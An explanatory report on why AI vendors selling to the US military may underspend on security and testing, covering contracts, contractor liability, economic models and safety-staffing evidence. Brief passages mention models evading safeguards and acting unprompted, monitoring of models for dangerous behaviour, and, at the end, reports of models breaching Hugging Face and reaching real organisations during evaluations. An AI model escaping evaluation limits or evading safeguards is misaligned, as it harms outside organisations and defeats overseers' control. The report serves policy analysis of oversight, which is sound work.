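# Vendor incentives and independent safety research for AI systems sold to government and military customers

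## What do governments buy from AI vendors, and what would checking it involve?

The United States government, especially its armed forces, buys advanced artificial intelligence from a small group of commercial companies. The company that develops or supplies a system is its vendor, or supplier. Vendors usually sell access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. The same model can summarise a regulation, write software or help a commander choose a target, and the vendor knows far more than any customer about how it was made and how it fails. This gap raises three questions: whether vendors spend too little on protecting their systems and showing that those systems work, whether a government can correct this through the terms on which it buys, and who should pay for testing and safety research, if not the vendor.

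### The market

The American military market for AI took its present shape in little more than a year. On 14 July 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which President Trump has since rebranded the Department of War) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with software tools instead of answering one question at a time. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). OpenAI gave some detail about its own share, listing health care for service members and their families, the analysis of acquisition data, and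 cyber defence.

A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and it can be far higher than the amount the government commits. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's award as a prototype agreement with a stated value of $200 million. Legally, the agreement is an "other transaction", which lets the military buy prototypes outside most ordinary procurement rules. The department obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 at the time of award, or one per cent of the stated value. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, shows that the obligated total was still about $2.0 million at the end of March 2026, while the end date had been pushed back a year to June 2027. OpenAI may well earn more from the Pentagon under other agreements, but the $800 million total of the four ceilings is not a measure of money spent.

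The broadest channel to users is GenAI.mil, a portal that the Department of War opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). (xAI, which originally developed Grok, is now part of SpaceX.) Anthropic's Claude is absent because the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on Claude's military use. By the time Grok was added, the department counted more than 1.7 million users among its roughly three million personnel. Much of what they do there is office work, such as planning, logistics, policy papers and travel forms.

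On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon went beyond office work, announcing agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks, which according to DW carry information up to the secret level. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* contains no prices, and no terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". Some of the eight companies are best known for things other than AI models: NVIDIA for chips, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle for renting out computing power. Reflection had not yet released any model to the public, as the US senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out two months later, so outsiders had no released model to assess. In the same letter, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) asked the defence secretary what internal testing his department does to compare the accuracy of different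 vendors' models for a given use.

Civilian agencies also buy AI, sometimes at prices unrelated to cost. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. GSA called this a "deep discount" (GSA, 2025), and the fee is too small to pay for any testing.

### Buying a model and commissioning a weapon

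In 2018 the Army began developing augmented-reality headsets for its combat troops, and it later gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to supply them. The partnership produced no effective prototype, and the Army later reassigned the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous systems (Toh and Ayoub, 2026, *The Business of Military AI*). This was an expensive failure of a familiar kind, since the Army had asked for a specific product, paid for its development, and could see that it had not received it.

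By the time a defence official negotiates for a frontier model, the vendor has already chosen the training data, the training method and the safeguards. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, observes that commercial industry mostly funds and advances AI for civilian applications, whereas national security needs and federal money drove other military technologies. The government can still have the model adapted, and the changes can be substantial, but this gives it much less control than specifying the product would. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on a version of ChatGPT fit for sensitive unclassified data began in February 2026, and an OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July. It arrived at the end of August.

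The product also keeps changing after the buyer has accepted it. When the Department of War launched ChatGPT Mil, it promised "additional features sequenced over time", and vendors replace the underlying models several times during an ordinary defence contract. Aircraft get upgrades too, but a single update to a model can alter its behaviour on every task at once, including tasks nobody meant to change, so a test report may no longer describe the system in use a few months later.

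A vendor that also has a large civilian business will set its priorities largely by what that business needs. Civilian users find many faults at no cost to the government, but they will not find those that appear only with military data or only when an enemy is trying to cause them.

Finally, vendors keep the inner workings of their systems to themselves, including the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds), the training data and their own test results. Toh and Ayoub doubt whether the Pentagon can get the data it would need to check proprietary systems and monitor their performance. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would require vendors with large defence contracts to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, what security incidents they have suffered,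 and when their models have evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. The bill's sponsors evidently do not think the department can count on getting this information now.

### From the vendor to the user

Few military users deal with a vendor directly. Claude's route into classified work, before the falling-out, involved the usual parties. Anthropic formed a partnership with Amazon Web Services and the data-analytics company Palantir in November 2024 (Rock-Torcivia, 2025, *OpenAI given $200 million contract with Department of Defense*). Anthropic supplied the model, Amazon was the cloud host that ran it in its data centres, and Palantir was the integrator that connected it to the customer's data and software. *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that when GenAI.mil started, Anthropic was the only one of its original partners whose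 models were also part of the department's classified workflows, which they reached through Palantir.

Each party in such a chain is well placed to check some things and badly placed to check others:

| Party | Can check | Cannot readily check |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor (Anthropic) | Weights, training data, behaviour in its own tests | What users ask on a classified network, and what comes of the answers |
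| Cloud host (Amazon Web Services) | Who logs in, whether anyone has altered the files | Whether the answers are right |
| Integrator (Palantir) | How the assembled product performs on a given task | How training shaped the model |
| Military user and the buying office | Whether answers match what people find on the ground | Why the model went wrong, or whether it has changed since last month |

Suppose a system of this kind labels a school bus as a military lorry. The cause may be a gap in the vendor's training data, an outdated map that the integrator connected, a setting on the host's servers, or a badly worded request. The user sees only the label and may not notice that it is wrong. Commanders are supposed to confirm such results, but Toh and Ayoub warn that they may become too willing to defer to the machine. To trace the fault, a tester would need adequate evaluation access at several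 points along the chain. Evaluation access is what a tester may see and do, and it ranges from sending the model prompts to inspecting its weights.

The same model can also reach users through several platforms. In 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was offering generative models through an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage software, through the department's analytics platform Advana, and through Maven Smart System, which the Army has used to help find and choose targets. A good test result on one platform is weak evidence of how the model will perform on another, because the data, instructions and stakes differ.

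### Securing, verifying and testing

Securing an AI system means protecting the model, its weights and its data from theft, tampering and manipulation. For example, a vendor can reduce the number of employees who can copy the weights. Verifying the system means producing evidence that it does what it is meant to do and nothing harmful. To verify a model that finds vehicles in satellite pictures, a tester could run it on several thousand pictures in which analysts have already marked every vehicle, then count the misses and false alarms. Assurance covers both activities and the evidence they produce.

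Security accreditation does not show that a model's answers are accurate, though the two are easy to confuse. Every model on GenAI.mil is accredited at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon grade for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified information. The grade concerns where data is stored and who can access it. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) similarly promises that military data will stay inside the government environment and will not train the company's public models. Those are real protections, but a model can have all of them and still give wrong answers. The Department of War also told its staff that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Checking that claim would require measuring the model's error rate with and without the search connection, which security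 accreditation does not do.

Tests also differ in purpose. Developmental testing is meant to find and fix faults while a system is still being built. The vendor often takes part, which helps because its engineers are the ones who can make the repairs. For example, engineers from the vendor and the Pentagon might give a chatbot five hundred old travel claims with known answers, discover that it misreads the allowance for overseas postings, and fix it before launch.

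In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its intended use. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones sent to Ukraine by American start-ups were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to defeat with fairly basic electronic jamming. An operational test would have had ordinary soldiers use the drones under jamming with no company technician nearby, which is in effect what Ukraine's army did during the war. For a language model, realistic conditions might mean a tired staff officer with incomplete reports and twenty minutes to write a summary.

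### Independent of whom?

For a buyer who distrusts a vendor's figures, independent testing means testing by a body that the vendor does not choose, pay or control. A third-party assessor is any outside firm that checks a product, even one that the vendor has picked and paid. Such a firm is not independent of the vendor, however good its engineers are.

A tester needs independence from the office that wants the purchase as well as from the vendor. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the 2025 awards, and the department has given it a leading role in spreading frontier AI through the forces. If it also ran the tests, the vendor would have no hold over it, but a bad result would embarrass the office. Warren noted that when the Pentagon announced its classified agreements, the only evidence of success it offered was usage figures (1.3 million people and tens of millions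 of prompts). An office that measures itself by such numbers has little reason to look for a fault that would take the product offline.

A government laboratory with no tie to the vendor and no stake in the contract may still be subject to political direction, because it may depend on a minister for its budget, staff and permission to publish. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its department-wide efforts to test and evaluate major weapons systems while the defence secretary is pressing for faster purchases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government, is part of the Commerce Department, so it answers to a member of the president's cabinet.

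Each kind of independence has a drawback. A tester with little contact with the vendor may never learn where the system is weak, and one with little contact with the buying office may spend months testing a use that no soldier has in mind. A tester that ministers don't control is also harder for voters to hold to account. Having one kind of independence doesn't guarantee the others. A private firm paid by the vendor can publish a finding that a minister would rather suppress, and a government laboratory can publish one that the vendor would rather suppress.

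## Why might a vendor spend too little on securing and verifying its own system?

A vendor spends too little on securing and verifying its system if another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of total harm, to itself and others, but the vendor doesn't spend it. The size of a vendor's security budget alone therefore doesn't show whether it is spending enough. Economists have described several ways underspending can happen even when everyone at the company is careful and honest. Each depends on assumptions that hold for some vendors but not others.

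### Losses that fall on other people

A company has little reason to pay for protection against losses that someone else will bear. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm would spend on security. The firm holds information that an attacker may try to steal or corrupt. Without extra protection, an attack succeeds with probability v. Spending z on security lowers that probability to S(z), and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The potential loss, L, is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The firm picks the z that maximizes [v − S(z)]·L − z, the benefit of security minus its cost. The later *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that this is equivalent to minimizing S(z)·L + z.

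In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm bears the whole loss. Suppose instead that an AI vendor bears only a share α of it, and the rest falls on the customer, its soldiers or bystanders. (Gordon and Loeb use α for something else.) The vendor now minimises α·S(z)·L + z. For example, suppose an attack is certain, L is $400 million, and S(z) = 0.25/(z + 1), one of the forms Gordon and Loeb study, with z in millions of dollars. The vendor then minimises 100α/(z + 1) + z, so it spends z = 10√α − 1.

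| Vendor's share of the loss (α) | Vendor spends ($m) | Chance of loss | Expected loss to everyone ($m) | Expected loss plus spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.5% | 10 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5% | 20 | 24 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 12.5% | 50 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 25% | 100 | 100 |

A vendor that bears 4 per cent of the loss spends $1 million on security and verification instead of $9 million, which makes the loss five times as likely. The extra $8 million would reduce expected losses by $40 million in total, but it would save the vendor only $1.6 million, so the vendor is financially better off not spending it.

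In the second row, a vendor that bears only a quarter of the loss still does a fairly good job, so on this curve the problem becomes severe only when α is small. The problem can be worse on other curves. Gordon and Loeb also study a function under which very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. In their example, with a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. If that firm bore less than about 68 per cent of the loss, it would spend nothing at any level of vulnerability. Nobody has established which curve describes the protection of a frontier model's weights, so the model is more reliable for the direction of the error than for its size.

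Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both families of curves, a firm that bears the entire loss should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it would expect with no protection. In the example above, the right figure is only 9 per cent. A vendor may therefore be spending the right amount on security even if it looks tiny beside what is at stake. But Gordon and Loeb say that they did not mean the model for national assets or catastrophic losses, which account for much of what a military customer fears. They also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, and a more cautious firm would spend more.

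### What sets the vendor's share

American law can lower α. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash in 1983 but drowned, and his father sued the manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000. The case reached the Supreme Court, which set the terms of the government contractor defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A contractor escapes liability under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Soldiers cannot sue the government over injuries in service, so where the defence applies they cannot recover damages from either the government or the contractor.

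One of the Supreme Court's examples suggests that an AI vendor may get less protection from this defence than a helicopter maker. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outwards, the government has no significant interest in that feature and the defence does not protect the maker. A general-purpose model that an agency buys unmodified looks much like a stock helicopter, though less so if the vendor trains it further to meet written military requirements. Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025), in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?*, doubts that new technologies fit the test, since it may be impossible to write reasonably precise specifications for them, and gives the Army's augmented-reality headset as an example.

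Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Boyle*, worried that a contractor would be immune from liability even if the government's approval was a "rubber stamp" from an official without the expertise to discover the defect. That worry is greater for AI, because the official knows so much less than the vendor.

The Supreme Court limited this defence more recently, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 an Afghan employee of the contractor Fluor, who was secretly working for the Taliban, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, killing five people. The Army blamed Fluor's lax supervision. The Court ruled six to three that an injured soldier's suit could go ahead, because *Boyle* protects a contractor only where the government directed the very thing that the suit challenges. A vendor that chose its own training data and safeguards would struggle to show that the government had directed a fault in them.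 According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, plaintiffs can now proceed by showing that what the company did differed from what the government wanted. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor…* (2026) points out that Congress could restore the protection by statute, and that it has already shielded contractors from suits over atomic weapons testing.

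Most military losses never lead to a lawsuit, and under current law this probably lowers α for an off-the-shelf model more than the contractor defence does. If a faulty summary sends a patrol down the wrong road, the result is a failed mission or a death in combat, and either is hard to trace to a company. Skubisz-Gonzalez notes that secrecy also restricts the evidence plaintiffs can obtain, so they may never learn whose part failed.

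Contracts also change α. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. If the government promised to cover everything above the first $16 million of the $400 million loss, α would fall from 1 to 0.04. Vendors have sometimes indemnified commercial customers instead, which raises α, at least for the losses the indemnity covers. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that AI providers have resorted to offering unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales.

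Making vendors bear the whole loss can save the government money even if they raise their prices to cover it. In the example, the change raises the vendor's expected costs from $3 million to $19 million, so the price might rise by $16 million. But if the government was bearing the other 96 per cent of the loss, it sheds $48 million of expected losses and saves $32 million overall. The standard objection to making vendors pay, which the Supreme Court relied on in *Boyle*, is that they will simply charge more. That objection is much stronger when the government has knowingly chosen the hazard, for instance by ordering a lighter aircraft with less armour, because the contractor can do nothing about such a risk except charge for it.

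A better reply is that a buyer and a vendor who both understand these figures don't need a court. The government can offer an extra $8 million for another $8 million of security, and both will be content. This works only if the government can tell whether it got the security it paid for.

### Quality the buyer cannot see

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers of used cars know which ones are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw them, which lowers the average quality and then the price again. Ross Anderson applied this reasoning to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He argued that buyers who cannot tell secure software from insecure software will not pay extra for security, so vendors have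 little reason to provide it.

Two vendors in the earlier example spend $9 million and $1 million on security. The more careful vendor has to charge $8 million more to earn the same profit. A buyer who could tell which system was more secure would gladly pay the difference, but one who sees similar demonstrations and brochures will choose the cheaper system. By the next sale, the careful vendor will have cut its security budget or dropped out.

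The conditions for this underspending are easy to meet in AI. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) compare the buyer of a complex model to an airline passenger, who cannot inspect the aviation software. They add that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all, and that its decisions are notoriously hard to explain. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how neural networks work internally, but vendors hold most of the tools for examining them.

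Unlike the seller in Akerlof's market, who knows whether the car is bad, an AI vendor may not know how its model will behave on a classified network, or even how likely the model is to have a serious flaw. Askell and colleagues warn that an overconfident company will underinvest for this reason alone. Ignorance on both sides weakens the lemons argument, since a vendor can't exploit knowledge it lacks. But it doesn't make the product safer, and it means that forcing the vendor to reveal everything it knows would not be enough.

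Buyers and sellers have also found ways around the lemons problem. Used-car dealers give warranties, which cost more to offer on a bad car than on a good one, and buyers return to dealers who treated them well. Certificates help where the buyer has reason to trust the certifier. Even without these, a buyer can watch for failures and adjust. Askell and colleagues accept that customers may learn about safety this way, but point out that waiting for failures is a poor method when a single one could be catastrophic or irreversible. The lemons problem may therefore correct itself within a few months for a travel-claims chatbot, but for software that helps choose targets, the correction comes after somebody has been killed.

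### Effort that follows the measure

Buyers usually respond to quality they cannot see by measuring what they can and paying for it, which creates a problem that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee has several tasks that compete for the same attention, and the employer can measure some of them much better than others. A strong reward for a measured task draws effort away from the rest. The employer may therefore do better with a weak reward or a flat salary, even though a strong reward would get more of the measured work done.

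An office buying an AI system for the military sees benchmark scores, delivery dates, accreditation certificates and the number of people who log in, but not how carefully the vendor searched the model for hidden flaws or how many employees could copy its weights. If an hour spent improving benchmark scores earns the vendor more than an hour spent searching for flaws, and both take the same effort, the vendor will spend every hour on the benchmark. The Pentagon cited one of these visible measures, usage counts, as evidence that its AI portal was a success.

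A buyer can fail to measure even what it cares about most, as the Army did with its Microsoft headset. Skubisz-Gonzalez describes a 2022 audit in which the defence department's Inspector General found that the product description included no measure of whether soldiers accepted the device, even though that was the Army's only test of whether the system was acceptable. He calls the resulting headset "nausea-inducing". The hardware was difficult to build anyway, so the missing measure can't be shown to have caused the nausea. But Microsoft had no numerical target for user acceptance, which would decide the programme's future.

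Adding a safety score to the contract encourages the vendor to improve whatever the score measures, but draws effort away from whatever it doesn't. Some of the system's behavior will always go unmeasured, because no test covers every input. A weakness of this argument is its assumption that security and verification compete with work on the features the buyer can see. Much assurance work serves both purposes. For example, engineers can use the same logs to detect an intruder and to find out why the service crashed. Where the same work improves both, rewarding the vendor for visible features does no harm.

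### Findings that help rivals

Some assurance, such as a better lock on Anthropic's server room, protects only the company that pays for it. Research can also benefit rivals. A method for detecting hidden behaviour in one language model will probably work on others, and once the discoverer has described it, rivals can use it at little cost. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a market will underinvest in research partly for this reason. Information costs much less to reproduce than to produce, so its producer collects only part of its value, and a smaller part when the research is more basic.

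Suppose a detection method would cost $8 million to develop and would be worth $5 million to each of four vendors, or $20 million in total. No vendor will pay $8 million alone for a $5 million benefit, and each would prefer to wait for another to develop the method. Askell and colleagues list this kind of free-riding on a front-runner's research among the ordinary advantages of entering a market late.

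A vendor can try to keep the method secret, or patent it. Secrecy gives it an edge over its rivals and restores part of the incentive to do the research, but the other three vendors must reinvent the method or do without it, and their customers stay exposed. Vendors also have selfish reasons to share safety findings. Publishing attracts good researchers, who like having their names on papers. And if one company's model caused a disaster, regulators and customers might turn against the whole industry, so a vendor gains something when its competitors become safer. Askell and colleagues include such shared losses among the conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Underinvestment should therefore be worst for findings that are general, laborious and unglamorous, such as careful studies of how often a known type of failure occurs in practice.

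### Racing

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, focus mainly on how competition affects safety. Their argument assumes that finishing first is worth more than finishing second, and that a dollar spent on safety adds less to a company's speed than a dollar spent elsewhere. If one company then cuts back on testing to move faster, its rivals' prospects worsen, so they cut back too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products.

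In a hypothetical example, two vendors each earn 10 if both test their systems thoroughly and 6 if both rush, because accidents reduce their earnings. If only one rushes, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. Each vendor earns more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 6. Economists call this a collective action problem. Such problems sometimes benefit customers, as when companies undercut one another in a price war. This one is harmful if customers can't see that tests were skipped or if outsiders suffer the accidents.

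Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better than pioneers, since they can copy the technology and avoid the pioneers' mistakes, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. They also ask why drug companies, which profit greatly from reaching the market early, do not race each other to the bottom. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for unsafe products. If that is right, racing mainly worsens the other causes of underspending. It does most damage where α is low and customers cannot see quality, and would do little if vendors bore the cost of their failures.

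A vendor's incentive to underspend also depends on how close its competitors are. A company with a long lead has less to gain by trading safety for speed. The Pentagon signs agreements with several vendors at once to avoid depending on any one of them, but this also keeps the competition close.

### Reasons not to look

Apart from the expense, a vendor may avoid testing because it could reveal a problem. The vendor may then have to tell the customer, postpone the sale, or explain in court what it knew and when.

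Suppose a model has a one in five chance of containing a serious fault. An undetected fault has a one in four chance of causing a $400 million loss, so its expected cost is $100 million. If the vendor finds the fault, the repair and the delayed sale cost $10 million. For a vendor that bears the whole loss, testing is worth $18 million on average. A vendor that bears only 4 per cent of the loss expects to pay $4 million for an undetected fault and $10 million for a detected one, so it would decline even a free test.

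A vendor has a financial reason not to look for faults in its system if it must act on what it finds. Without that duty, it could ignore any fault it found, so it would lose nothing by looking.

The Supreme Court addressed only half of this problem in *Boyle*. It required contractors to warn the government of known dangers because they would otherwise have "some incentive" to withhold them, since a warning might disrupt the contract and silence would produce no liability. But the requirement covers only dangers "known to the supplier", so a supplier that never ran the test has nothing to report. The Court rejected a stricter rule, under which a contractor that took a real part in the design would have had to warn of its risks and mention safer alternatives it could reasonably have been expected to know. It did so partly because the rule would put a contractor at risk "unless it identifies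 all design defects". That burden would have been heavy, but it would also have given contractors a reason to look for defects.

Publishing results carries a similar risk. AI developers issue system cards, documents that describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* explains that these can serve as evidence in court. If a company builds a companion app on a new model despite a card indicating that the model is worse at recognising certain kinds of content, a plaintiff could argue that the company should have known better. A false or misleading card can also create liability under federal consumer law and, in California, under a 2025 statute on frontier AI. A cautious lawyer might conclude that keeping a card accurate but vague carries the least legal risk.

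However, faults tend to come out. With more than a million users, somebody will find an error that the vendor chose not to look for, and by then it will cost more to fix. Courts can also treat a failure to make reasonable checks as negligence in itself. After *Hencely*, the contractor defence fails when a contractor departs from its instructions, as it would by skipping tests its contract required. A vendor is therefore most tempted to skip a test when nobody has ordered it and nobody else is likely to find the fault.

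### What pushes the other way

Vendors do test their systems despite these pressures, and several of their reasons are commercial. A company that expects to sell to the same customers in ten years has a reputation to protect. Askell and colleagues count this among the main market incentives for safety, although they also cite evidence that the link between safety failures and lost reputation is not simple.

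Business customers want many of the same safeguards as armies. A bank, for example, does not want its records stolen or its documents misread. Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that uncertainty about such risks is a major barrier to the adoption of AI. In their formula, a purchase is worth its expected return minus the spread of possible outcomes multiplied by the buyer's aversion to risk. If a system has an expected return of $10 million and a spread of $8 million, it is worth $6 million to a buyer with a risk-aversion factor of 0.5. Testing that halved the spread would raise this to $8 million, and the vendor could charge for the difference if the buyer believed the results.

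Insurers can also push vendors to spend more on security. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that owners of commercial buildings replaced roofs and made other repairs when their premiums rose, and that cyber insurers charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. They add that AI is harder to insure because insurers cannot easily see inside a model, and because a single fault in a model that thousands of companies rely on can produce thousands of claims at once.

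Vendors also have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues assume profit-seeking companies in order to study a bad case, but say they do not find the assumption plausible. Many of the people who run these companies care what their products do. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's military use suggests that a vendor will sometimes risk valuable government business on principle. The dispute is weaker evidence that vendors will spend enough on assurance, since a company can hold firm views on how customers use its model and still underspend on checking it.

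Finally, much safety work also improves the product. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Vendors also have a commercial interest in guarding their weights, because a thief who copies them takes an asset that was expensive to create. For that commercial loss, α is close to 1. But if a hostile army then uses the stolen model, the harm falls on others, and the vendor has no commercial reason to count that harm when deciding how much to spend on security.

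### How a military buyer differs

These pressures protect the military best where its needs match those of other customers, and the clearest difference is its enemies. Gordon and Loeb treat the chance of an attack as fixed and outside the firm's control. Suppose that commercial customers face a 10 per cent chance of attack and the vendor bears the entire loss. In the earlier example, the vendor would spend about $2.2 million, and an attack would succeed 7.9 per cent of the time. If the vendor sells the same model to a military customer and an attack becomes certain, the right amount to spend rises to $9 million, but a vendor that keeps its commercial safeguards still spends $2.2 million. A capable adversary also searches for the weakest point instead of attacking at random, and may save what it finds for a war, so a year without incidents is weaker evidence of security for a military system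 than for a bank's.

Secrecy weakens reputation as a check on vendors. If a model fails on a classified network, newspapers and other customers do not hear of it, and outside researchers cannot reproduce it. Rare use has a similar effect. Some military systems are used mostly in the first days of a conflict, so the buyer cannot learn their faults gradually, as an airline does with an engine.

In other respects the military is better placed than most customers. It is a very large buyer with its own engineers and laboratories, and it can ask for evidence that ordinary subscribers would not be given. It also bears many of the losses when a system fails. Unlike a bystander injured by a faulty system, it negotiates with the vendor before every purchase and can put a price on its own risks. The lemons problem should be milder for such a buyer, provided it uses its expertise and does not let the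 pressure to buy quickly override it.

The military also buys repeatedly from the same few companies, so a vendor that disappoints it risks losing future contracts. That risk should be a strong incentive to make an office chatbot reliable, because many thousands of people see its mistakes every working day, but it is a much weaker incentive for a system whose first serious test is a war.

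## What evidence is there that vendors spend too little?

Particular decisions are better evidence that a vendor spends too little than its safety budget, which can't show this alone. A vendor underspent if it left out a precaution it knew about and could afford, and the likely harm outweighed the cost. The case is stronger if a rival had already taken the same precaution. But if a vendor has worked on a problem for years with plenty of money and still can't solve it, the problem is probably hard, and a larger budget might have helped little.

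Vendors have to choose among many possible safety studies without knowing which failures will occur. After a failure, the study that could have prevented it therefore looks like a more obvious choice than it was at the time.

### Staff, money and computing power

The simplest measure is headcount. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, roughly estimated how many people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, she counted about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 per cent. OpenAI accounts for about 200 of the 373 and xAI for two or three.

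The share of staff who work on safety depends heavily on how safety work is defined. An engineer who spends one day a week hardening the servers that hold a model's weights protects customers, but she is not a full-time safety employee. If the remaining staff spent an average of 5 per cent of their time on such tasks, the share would rise from 3.4 to about 8 per cent. A company can also inflate the count by labelling a team "safety" when it mostly filters profanity from a chatbot's replies.

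Most vendors could disclose how much they spend on safety but choose not to. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without giving their sizes. The index's expert reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, the developer of Grok, but xAI did not return the survey, so it may have had safety staff that the reviewers did not know about.

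Spending on safety research is harder to trace than staffing. Epoch AI, a research group, used press reports to break down Anthropic's 2025 costs of about $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for computing power for research and training, $2.7 billion for computing power for serving customers, and $2.9 billion for staff. The staff figure includes safety researchers' pay and the research figure includes the cost of their experiments, but an outsider can't separate out either one. OpenAI's non-profit foundation has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", but the company did not divide the sum between them in its survey answer.

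Any shortfall is unlikely to be due to a lack of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, so it had uses for the cash. But hiring 500 more security engineers at $1 million a year each would cost less than half of one per cent of the cash on hand, though the company might struggle to find 500 good ones.

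OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. If that activity took up 30 per cent of the company's computing power, the monitors would need about another 6 per cent of the company's total. This is still a substantial cost, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company would not pass it on directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

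All these figures cover whole companies, and none separates out what a vendor spends on checking the model versions it sells to governments, the figure a military buyer would most want.

### The promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to that amount. Senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget rounds.

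The promise was vague enough to be hard to break. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team actually got about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. If OpenAI meant the last of the three schedules, that share was still on track when it closed the team.

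The refused requests are stronger evidence than the missed percentage, because the team had experiments it wanted to run and managers gave the company's chips to other projects. One source said that the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish a study in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Responding to criticism from Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and resigned, OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company needed to keep increasing its safety work to match the stakes. They also favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. A company can reasonably prefer one kind of research to another, so the episode is better evidence that OpenAI broke its promise to one team than that it cut safety work overall.

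### Models that got out

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Constellation Research's *We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* describes OpenAI's new controls as a response to that breach. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

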